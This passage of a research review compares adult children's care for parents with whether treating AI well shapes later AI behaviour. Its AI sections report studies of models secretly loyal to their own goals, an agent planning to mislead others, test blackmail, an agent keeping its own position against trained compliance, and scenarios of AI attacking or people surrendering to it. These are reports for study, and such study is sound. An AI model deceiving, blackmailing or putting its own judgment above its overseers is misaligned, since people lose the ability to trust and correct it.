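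Only the grandson was repaying care he received as a child. The daughter was repaying help she received as an adult, so she might have felt the same debt after a different childhood. When people say they help out of reciprocity, researchers therefore have to ask what they are repaying before counting the answer as evidence that early care has an effect.

Both sets of interviews covered people already giving or getting support, so they can't show how common these motives are, and neither can the interviews with survivors of abuse.

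### Scales of duty and closeness

Researchers can also measure how strongly people feel a duty to help, without asking for their reasons, and then check whether those who feel it more strongly help more. Silverstein did this with 379 pairs of mothers and children from the Californian Longitudinal Study of Generations. In 2000, the mothers were 72 on average and the children 48. The children reported how often they helped with chores, transport, illness and personal care, and their answers gave a score from 0 to 28.

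The survey measured filial norms with six questions about how much responsibility adult children with families of their own should have for old parents in need, regardless of the sacrifices involved. The questions covered topics such as company, personal care, money and housing, and together they gave a score from 0 to 24. The mothers answered in 1985 and the children in 2000.

The analysis compared each child's sense of duty with the average for the brothers and sisters in the study. Here is an invented example with two families:

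| | Family A | Family B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scores of the three children | 22, 18, 14 | 12, 8, 4 |
| Family average | 18 | 8 |
| Difference from the average | +4, 0, −4 | +4, 0, −4 |

The most dutiful child in family B counts the same as the most dutiful child in family A, even though the child in family B feels less duty than every child in family A.

Overall, children with a stronger sense of duty than their siblings didn't help their mothers more, but they did if their mother also believed strongly in filial duty. When the mother's belief was weaker, the children's beliefs had little to do with how much they helped. Silverstein interprets this as a sign that mothers pass on moral capital and direct it towards the child most likely to use it.

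The evidence for this interpretation is weak. If there were no real relationship, chance would produce a pattern at least this strong up to about 7 times in 100, which is above the usual cutoff of 5. The pattern appeared when the researchers compared siblings but not when they used the children's original scores. The sibling comparison also can't detect the effect of a mother teaching all her children the same strong sense of duty.

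It is also uncertain whether the children's beliefs led them to help, because they reported their beliefs and their help in the same survey. A daughter who ends up doing her mother's shopping every week may come to believe that daughters should do this. Silverstein notes that a mother and child could also have similar values because they have similar positions at work, rather than because the mother taught the child.

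Other results also suggest that believing in duty isn't enough. Among the same Californian families, Parrott and Bengtson had linked family obligation to exchanges with fathers but not with mothers. *Evolution of the Conceptualization of Filial Piety in the Global Context*, a review, reports that early studies found no clear relation between how much parents expected from their children and how much support they got. A mother may believe her son ought to visit, but he may disagree, or agree and still not visit.

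Part of the difficulty may be that the questions are too general. Ganong and Coleman distinguish a norm about what children in general should do from the obligation a person feels to their own parent. A woman may say that children in general have total responsibility for their parents and still think she owes her own mother nothing, because her mother never protected her. Silverstein used general questions because people are less tempted to flatter themselves when the question isn't about them, but such questions may miss the obligation that affects behaviour.

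Psychologists who study Chinese families distinguish two forms of filial piety, one based on duty and one on affection. *The History and the Future of the Psychology of Filial Piety* traces the first to the child's role in the family hierarchy and the second to the bond between parent and child. Duty can lead children to support their parents even when the relationship is weak, much as moral capital can. Early affection would then matter mainly for people whose filial piety rests on their bond with their parents.

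Studies of closeness report stronger associations. *The Role of Attachment in Emotional Support Provision in Adult Child–Parent Relationships* (Carasso, Segel-Karpas and Estlein, 2026) surveyed 104 parent–child pairs in Israel. The parents averaged about 68 years old and the children about 36. Parent and child filled out separate questionnaires about attachment avoidance (discomfort with being close to someone and relying on them), attachment anxiety (worry about being rejected), and how much emotional support each gave the other.

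A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in one measure that goes with the other. The correlations with the emotional support that children said they gave were:

| Measure | Correlation | Share of variation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Child's own avoidance | −0.64 | 41% |
| Child's own anxiety | −0.51 | 26% |
| Parent's avoidance | −0.45 | 20% |
| Parent's anxiety | −0.28 | 8% |

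The first figure is far larger than anything the long panel studies found for practical help, but it probably exaggerates the influence of affection, because the same person answered both sets of questions and the questions overlap. One question about support was whether the parent felt comfortable sharing fears with the child. A son who finds closeness with his mother uncomfortable will almost certainly score low on both scales.

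The parent's avoidance is a better guide because a different person reported it. Even so, 20 percent is a lot for research on families. It may reflect the parent's coldness when the child was small, or the parent and child may have grown apart since. Carasso and colleagues measured everything at one time, so they can't distinguish between these explanations. Participants also chose which parent or child would take part with them, and few people would invite a parent they no longer speak to.

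*Role of Emotional Attachment and Reciprocity in Sons’ Perceived Care Motivation* (Wakui, Hirayama and Kai, 2021) surveyed 1,322 men in Japan, aged about 45 on average, about their motivation to give parents and parents-in-law five types of support, including practical help. Emotional attachment predicted motivation for every type. Reciprocity, inferred from who had done the rearing, was linked only to motivation to help mothers-in-law with money, housework and hospital visits.

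This result is weaker evidence for affection than it looks, because the comparison between the two motives was uneven. Presumably almost all the men had been brought up by their own mothers, so that upbringing can't distinguish willing sons from unwilling ones, even if every son feels indebted for it. Attachment varies much more. The study also measured motivation rather than actual help, and a man who is willing to take his mother to hospital may still leave it to his wife.

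Sommer and Buhl, who study the years when children are grown up and parents are still healthy, cite earlier work in which affection, closeness and support already received all influenced support between the generations. This fits the interviews better than a picture in which one motive wins. The studies with the most direct measures each cover only part of the comparison:

| Study | What people reported | Obligation | Reciprocity | Affection |
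| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vignettes of 2009 | What an invented child should pay | A usual reason | A usual reason | Came up more after divorce or remarriage |
| Silverstein | Practical help they gave | No link alone, uncertain link if the mother shared it | Not compared | Not compared |
| Carasso and colleagues | Emotional support they gave | Not compared | Not compared | Strong link |
| Wakui and colleagues | Motivation to help | Not compared | Link only for mothers-in-law | Link for every type of support |

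None of these studies compared all three motives as predictors of the help children actually gave. Affection looks strongest in studies that measure emotional support or motivation, and obligation looks strongest when people judge a stranger's case. The ranking of the motives could therefore reflect what researchers asked about as much as why children help.

### Stated reasons and actual help

The Health and Retirement Study also records help to parents, so Cox and Soldo could compare what people said with what they did. They looked at participants who had at least one living parent when the study began. Some of the women had since given a parent or parent-in-law at least 100 hours of personal care, or at least $500. Perhaps surprisingly, 22 percent of these women did not reject the statement that some people think they're selfish, compared with 14 percent of women who hadn't helped.

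Among people who had not yet helped, the pattern was reversed. Those with a better opinion of themselves were more likely to be helping their parents two years later. Cox and Soldo speculate that kind people do help more but come to think less well of themselves as they do it. For example, a daughter may discover that her patience has limits, or hear from her mother that she isn't doing enough.

If they are right, the timing of the question can reverse the answer. A survey of current carers might make warm, generous people look grudging, while the same questions a few years earlier would have identified them as likely carers. The comparisons involved at most about 400 women and 185 men, and they concerned self-image, not motives, but reasons for helping could change in the same way. Someone who starts helping out of love may say, after three years of broken sleep, that she does it because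 she has to.

Economists usually avoid the problem by studying what people choose rather than what they say. Porter and Adams (2015) did this in *For Love or Reward?*, using an experiment on how adult children give to their parents.

Such an experiment can change what a gift costs and show who still gives. Suppose a son can keep $10 or send it to his mother, and he sends it. If he still sends it when she will never find out who it came from, he can't be hoping for anything in return.

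But he might be sending it out of love, out of duty, or to repay her for his childhood, and his choice would look the same in each case. To tell these motives apart, a researcher would also have to ask him about them, preferably before his mother needs help, and then record what he does once she needs it.

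## Whether treatment of AI now could shape later care

Some researchers apply the comparison with parents and children to artificial intelligence (AI), suggesting that if people treat today's AI systems well, later and more powerful systems will be more likely to treat people well. Humans would then be like ageing parents, who may come to depend on children they can no longer control. Most of the evidence concerns large language models, programs that learn to continue text and that developers then train to act as assistants.

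### Raising AI like a child

Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, argue that developers can't keep very capable AI under control for ever. Control would have to succeed indefinitely, and a single failure could be catastrophic. They also think control could provoke the revolt it is meant to prevent, and quote the philosopher Ward: "Unjust repression often leads to revolution." They propose "autonomy-supporting parenting" instead, which has four parts:

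- Developers give strong guidance at first.
- They gradually hand over decisions, starting in limited areas.
- They maintain the relationship through dialogue and negotiation, not control.
- They aim for values that the system has made its own, not mere compliance.

In practice, developers would include a system's preferences in its training rewards, negotiate its written principles with it, and discuss updates with it instead of announcing a shutdown. Mossakowski and Grass expect systems treated this way to be more stable, to cheat and deceive less, and to make better decisions in situations that neither the training data nor the rules cover. They accept that handing over control is risky, but think trying to keep it is riskier.

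They haven't tested these predictions. Their one practical example is Cade, a system of four cooperating agents built on Anthropic's language model Claude. Cade's operator at first approved each action Cade took outside its workspace, but over about three months came to check only the results. Cade keeps a log of cases in which its trained compliance conflicted with positions it had recorded earlier. It complied unnoticed in six cases and kept to its recorded position in one. There was no second Cade under strict control for comparison, so nobody can tell whether the operator's approach made any difference.

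In 1950, Alan Turing compared training a machine to educating a child, though Mossakowski and Grass object that he thought of education only as reward and punishment. In *Theories of Parenting and Their Application to Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Croeser and Eckersley suggested that AI might become dangerous "because we fail at parenting it". They were partly concerned with prejudice in training data, but they also questioned the assumption that people may switch off or rewrite a system at will. They wrote that an intelligent system might react in many ways, not all of them hostile, to learning that its makers repeatedly delete and modify it.

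Measures of how parents treated their children in adolescence only weakly predict how much practical help those children later give them, and some people care for parents who abused them. This gives some reason to doubt that a well-treated AI system would do much for people, or that a badly treated one would rebel.

### Why the comparison may fail

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that reciprocity makes sense for AI systems only while people can benefit them. A rational agent that helps in the hope of a return does so only if the return is likely to be worth more than what it gives up. Systems about as capable as people might gain from cooperating with us, but far more capable ones would gain little and might cooperate with each other instead. Hendrycks notes that people rarely cooperate with ravens because the two have no strong reciprocal relationship.

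This is the same final-period problem a mother faces when a stroke leaves her unable to reward her daughter, except that people would lose that power because AI systems had surpassed them.

One answer is that trade can benefit both sides even if one side is better at everything. Suppose an AI system can do 100 units of research or 50 repairs in an hour, while a person can do 1 unit of research or 5 repairs. Five repairs would take the system a tenth of an hour, in which it could do 10 units of research. If it gives the person 5 units of research in exchange for the repairs, it comes out 5 units ahead. But if it could use the person's land and electricity to produce more than 5 units an hour, it would gain more by taking them than by trading. Trade alone therefore wouldn't protect people from a system whose only goal was output.

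Hendrycks also doubts that kinship or moral reasoning would help. He notes that people are more closely related to cows than to AI, and we treat cows badly. Reasoning would make intelligent systems kind only if moral truths exist, reason can find them, they favour people, and the systems act on them. He is more hopeful about incentives, internalised norms and institutions. His argument is therefore stronger against expecting AI to repay us than against training it to care. However, he adds that competition may favour selfish systems even if some developers build generous ones.

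Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*. An AI system that acts like a friend does so because of choices its makers have made, and they can change those choices. When an update stopped the companion app Replika from returning users' sexual advances, some users who had become attached to their companions were distressed. However kindly they had treated their companions, they had no protection against the company's decision.

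Earp and colleagues distinguish caring about someone from caring behaviour. A nurse may wash a patient only because it is her job, and will probably stop when she is no longer paid. A friend who cares about the patient has a reason to continue. Earp and colleagues assume that current and near-future AI systems feel nothing, so a system can provide caring behaviour without caring about anyone. If so, people also can't improve a system's wellbeing, and the system has received nothing to repay.

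If they are right, treatment can matter only by changing something that shapes a system's behaviour. This might include the text it learns from, the training its makers give it, its memory of past conversations, or the promises people make to it.

### What later systems read

Language models learn from text that includes accounts of how people use and treat AI. If those accounts change how the next model behaves, the way people treat AI now could have an effect that no developer intended.

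In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether writing about AI affects models trained on it. They compared four versions of a model, each trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One learned from ordinary text and another from text with most mentions of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text with about 1 percent invented documents added, which described AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one version and well for the other.

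The researchers then gave each model thousands of dilemmas with two possible actions. In one, a system designing its successor could make it loyal to its developers' goals or secretly to its own. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action, separately for dilemmas like those in the invented documents and for dilemmas the documents didn't cover:

| Text the model learned from | Dilemmas like those in the documents | Other dilemmas |
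| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most mentions of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Documents about good behaviour had a large effect, even on dilemmas they didn't cover. Documents about bad behaviour had a small effect on similar dilemmas and none on the others. Choosing the bad action 51 percent of the time doesn't show a preference for it, since a model answering at random would choose it 50 percent of the time.

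Part of the effect survived when the researchers trained all four models to be assistants. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about good behaviour chose the bad action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on text about bad behaviour also did better than the ordinary-text model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to train away. But when they added documents about bad behaviour only late in the earlier training, some of the harm lasted after assistant training.

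The models were much smaller than leading systems, and they were tested on choosing between two written options, which is easier than behaving well over a long task. The main limitation for the question of treatment is that the documents described how AI behaves, not how people treat it. The experiment resembles telling a child stories about good and bad children more than it resembles parenting the child well or badly.

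Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, came closer by varying how training documents portrayed people. They took 1,625 real situations in which people had used AI and wrote matched sets of documents about them, giving the users either prosocial or antisocial intentions. They trained a separate copy of the model Qwen3-32B on each set. The training changed what the models stated about users and their broader judgments of how safe and good the world is.

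It also changed how the models behaved in trust games. In a typical trust game, the first player has $10 and can send any part of it to the second. The amount sent triples, and the second player decides how much to return. A selfish first player gains by sending money only if more than a third of the tripled amount comes back. For example, if half comes back, the first player gets $1.50 for each dollar sent.

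Models trained on antisocial descriptions predicted lower returns and sent less money than models trained on prosocial ones. The effect was specific to people, and to users of chatbots in particular. The lower predictions could explain the smaller payments, so the result is not evidence of resentment. Distrust can still do harm, however. In a simulation where several agents shared a resource, a single agent trained on antisocial descriptions caused every group that would otherwise have sustained the resource to exhaust it. That agent had privately planned to mislead the others.

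The models' stated beliefs shifted even when antisocial documents made up only 1 percent of the training tokens. Suppressing descriptions of the assistant's behavior didn't remove the shift, and text about misbehaving AI didn't reproduce it. How people behave in these documents therefore seems to matter separately from how AI behaves.

Even so, a user's intentions aren't the same as how the user treats the AI. Someone can politely ask a chatbot for help cheating a neighbour, or swear at it while organising a charity run. Kumar and colleagues' result makes it more plausible that accounts of cruelty to AI would change later models, but they didn't test this directly.

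In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, one percent was also a lot of text, about 5 billion tokens before the final stage of training. If an ordinary conversation has 1,000 tokens, that is 5 million conversations with the same slant. One user's manners are unlikely to matter at that scale, but the habits of millions of users might.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that AI assistants absorb traits from human characters they resemble, even in stories that don't mention AI. The researchers trained models on short stories about people who help others and have an odd habit. In one set, the helpers started talking about bees whenever someone told them not to do something. If the assistant later did the same, it must have learned it from the stories, because ordinary training wouldn't produce such a strange habit. Stories about how servants, nurses or grown children respond to bad treatment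 might therefore affect AI assistants too.

This route resembles Cox and Stark's demonstration effect, in which children learn how to treat their parents by watching how their parents treat the grandparents. The result in trust games is also a little like attachment, since a child who has learned to expect comfort trusts people more readily. But unlike an infant, who learns from her own experience, a model learns from text about what happened to others. Invented documents worked in all these experiments, so developers who wanted trusting models could write stories about kind users without anyone actually having to be kind.

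### Care as part of training

Developers can also train a system to care about people, much as parents teach duty. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new "constitution" that sets out how its model Claude should think and behave. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* that the company was moving away from a simple list of rules and accepted that Claude might have "some kind of consciousness or moral status". According to Mossakowski and Grass, the constitution gives Claude some independence but leaves ultimate goals and final decisions to people.

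Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* describes training a model on situations very similar to a test in which earlier models sometimes resorted to blackmail. Blackmail became much rarer in the test, but the model did no better in a separate assessment. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI systems behaving admirably improved behaviour more widely, even though this material looked nothing like the tests. Examples of good behaviour were often not enough on their own, and explaining why some actions were better than others was more effective.

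Anthropic points out that training an AI on examples similar to the test can also hide bad behaviour without removing much of it. Parents have a similar problem with a child who behaves well only when there are visitors. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but the experiment by Tice and colleagues independently supports the claim about stories.

The finding about explanations would complicate any test of autonomy-supporting parenting. Suppose a developer negotiates with one copy of a model and gives orders to another, and the first copy is more honest. Negotiation involves a lot of explaining, so the explanations might have caused the difference. A fair test would give both copies the same reasons and let only one copy influence the decisions.

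Training an AI to care for people resembles instilling moral capital, the norms that lead children to help even a parent who did little for them. If training works as well as those norms do, a developer could treat a system badly and still get good care from it. Past kindness would then matter less, unless it also makes the training more effective. Kindness might have that effect in families, because children may be more willing to adopt the values of a parent they like. No experiment described here tests whether the same is true of AI.

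Another difference is that a parent who has taught her son duty can only hope that it lasts, while a developer can retrain an AI system. Retraining can correct mistakes, but a later owner could also use it to remove the system's care for its users. People who rely on the system would then have the same problem as the Replika users.

Since August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has proposed reversing the roles by giving AI "maternal instincts", so that it looks after people as a mother looks after her child. This wouldn't require people to have been kind to AI first, because a mother cares for a newborn that has done nothing for her. Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, argues that a machine must first be a child and learn to care, and builds a small artificial world to study how it might learn.

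In this world a few simulated people become thirsty, and the network can bring them water or work on its own task. Balogh compares the choice to that of a child who is playing a video game when someone asks for a drink. He proves that if neither a learner's goals nor its inputs depend on what happens to other people, it will learn the same behaviour no matter what counts as harm, so care has to come from outside the learner's own reward.

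It also matters how the care enters the decision. Suppose bringing water is worth 3 to the network and its own task is worth 10. Developers could try to make it help in several ways:

| Rule for the network's own task | Task worth 10 | Task worth 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subtract a penalty of 20 | −10, so it helps | 10, so it ignores the person |
| Multiply its value by 0.2 | 2, so it helps | 6, so it ignores the person |
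| Forbid it while someone needs help | It helps | It helps |

A large enough reward can outweigh a penalty, though not a prohibition, just as a large enough burden can outweigh a daughter's affection and sense of duty when she decides whether to drive her mother. In Balogh's experiments, networks with a protected prohibition caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes, even though the "mother" network that had taught them was gone.

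The guarantee holds only in worlds that the designer has fully described, and the main one has just 27 kinds of situation. It also depends on protecting the prohibition from later changes. Hinton expects that a caring system won't want to switch off its care, but Balogh has no general result showing that a system would keep the mechanism if it had the choice.

### Effects within a conversation

An AI system can also respond to how its current partner treats it. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) examines repeated games in which each player can cooperate or defect. The table shows how often some of the models cooperated, depending on what their partner had just done:

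| Model | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 88.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 74.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 5.1% | 63.4 |
| GPT-4o | 67.2% | 18.3% | 48.9 |

These models clearly respond to what their partner does. Some of the difference may arise because cooperation comes in runs, so a partner who has just cooperated has usually been cooperating for a while. The models also differ a lot. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) summarises an earlier study in which Llama-3 played 100 rounds against opponents who moved at random, and was much more inclined to cooperate than people are.

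Of all the routes, this one comes closest to reciprocity. But rewarding cooperation and punishing defection is also a good strategy for a selfish player who expects more rounds. Models may follow it because it is presumably very common in the game theory they were trained on. High cooperation in the middle of a game therefore can't show that a model would help a partner who has nothing left to offer.

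If models repaid kindness, they should consistently do better work for people who ask politely. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 50 multiple-choice questions, each written in five tones. The model got 80.8 percent right when the questions were very polite and 84.8 percent when they were very rude, a difference of two questions in 50.

The difference nearly disappeared with more questions. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) reports ten runs of 570 questions in each tone. GPT-4o averaged 88.7 percent accuracy on polite questions and 89.0 percent on rude ones. Length changed more than accuracy, averaging 1,366 tokens for polite questions and 1,199 for rude ones.

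Other studies found that rudeness led to worse answers. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) tested GPT, Gemini and Llama models, which did worse on very rude questions than on neutral or very polite ones in 27 of 36 comparisons and better in 5. In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) rated 22,500 responses on qualities such as clarity and depth. Polite requests improved average quality by up to 11 percent, but the effect varied between models and languages.

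These mixed results suggest that tone affects a model in the same way as any other change of wording. Extra polite words might distract a model from an exam question, but they might also make a request look like part of a careful discussion, which the model would tend to continue carefully. Both effects could occur without any desire to repay kindness.

These effects normally end with the conversation. A chat doesn't change a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, so being kind in one conversation gives a user no advantage in the next unless something carries the record over.

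A memory file is one way to carry the effects of early treatment into later sessions. Cade keeps a diary and reads it at the start of each session. It calls this "adoption, not persistence" because it decides whether to accept what an earlier session wrote. A record of kind treatment could affect Cade's behaviour for as long as the file exists, but anyone with access could delete the record or add false entries. Nobody can replace a daughter's memories of her mother with someone else's, although her memories are unreliable too.

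Developers can also train the next model on old conversations or on lessons drawn from them. Croeser and Eckersley argue that "parenting" can continue from one version to the next even when the systems remember nothing, because developers see how a model behaves, change the data or the design, and train a new one. The effect of a conversation depends on what developers choose to keep from it. For example, they might use abusive conversations to train later models to stay calm, in which case the abuse would make those models more patient.

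### Promises to AI systems

People can also make commitments to AI systems, hoping to give later ones a reason to cooperate. Anthropic has committed to keep the weights of its publicly released models and to interview models about their preferences before retiring them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement. Anthropic reports that the model asked it to standardise the interviews and to better support users attached to a particular model. The company then wrote a standard procedure and published a support page.

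Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, and it remained available to paying users afterwards. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives safety and the models' possible welfare as reasons for concern about retirement, and says the company hopes to make past models publicly available again. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi welcomed these steps as going beyond anything he had seen from other AI companies, but thought there was much more to do.

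The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have proposed protecting people by giving AI systems rights to own property and make contracts. A system that can earn and keep money by trading has something to lose if it attacks its trading partners, while one that people can switch off at any time has less reason to hold back.

A simple game shows why trust matters between people and an AI system. Each side gets 4 if both cooperate. A side that attacks gets 2 whatever the other does, and a side that cooperates while the other attacks gets nothing. If the other side cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 4p on average, so it is better than attacking only when p is above one half. If people made a promise and the system believed it, p could rise enough to prevent an attack that neither side wants.

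Totschnig (2025) uses a game of this kind to argue that humanity should surrender first if AI is likely enough to be cooperative. Mossakowski and Grass think this is far too pessimistic, because real relationships allow more than one move and more choices than attack or surrender. They hope instead for a "peace contract", in which each side recognises the other and commits itself through institutions.

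They acknowledge that this is far off. For people and AI to look after each other's interests reliably, each side would have to understand what the other wants, believe that the other is trying to help, and be able to respond to broken promises. They say current AI development meets none of these conditions. Developers can't see clearly what their systems aim at, and the systems have no reason to think people are trying to maximise their welfare and no way to deal with people who break their word.

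Promises of this kind resemble the strategic bequest because both offer a future benefit in exchange for good behaviour. The final-period problem also applies, because people would have no leverage once AI systems could take whatever they were being offered. Contracts might delay that point by making cooperation more profitable, but courts would still have to be able to enforce them against a stronger party.

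The comparison with a bequest also fails because the system that benefits isn't the one whose help people will need. A daughter who helps her mother inherits the house herself, but keeping Opus 3 available gives nothing to a system built in 2035, which can only take it as a sign of how people are likely to treat AI. Storing weights is also presumably much cheaper than keeping a model in service, so a later system might learn little from the storage about whether people would keep a promise that became expensive.

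### Evidence of gratitude

A grateful daughter knows that her mother meant to help her, and wants to do something for her in particular, even if she gets nothing back. An AI system can thank a user, return a favour in a game or ask a company to look after people who liked the system. These actions resemble gratitude, but a system that had learned how grateful people behave would do the same whether or not it was grateful.

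Asking an AI system whether it feels anything doesn't settle whether it does. Mossakowski and Grass accept that nobody outside a system can verify what it says about its inner life. They answer the objection that Cade's reports are only sophisticated compliance by saying that its operator confirmed how it is built and that it records its own failures. That is evidence that the architecture exists, but not that Cade feels anything. Retirement interviews have the same weakness, because the training that produced the model also shaped its answers.

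Behaviour could provide somewhat better evidence. Suppose two people have cooperated equally often with a system, one by making a real sacrifice and the other by accident. In the last round, the system can give money to either of them. Neither will find out where it came from, and nobody has trained the system on similar cases. If it consistently chose the person who made the sacrifice, neither hope of a return nor a simple rule of copying the partner's last move would explain the choice. The system might still be imitating the many stories in which people repay a sacrifice.

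Why an AI system helps people matters for predicting what it will do later. A system that helps because of a line in its memory file may stop when someone deletes the line, and one that helps because of its training may stop when a new owner retrains it. People who need help may still not care whether the system feels grateful, just as an old man who needs a lift may not care whether his son comes out of love or duty.
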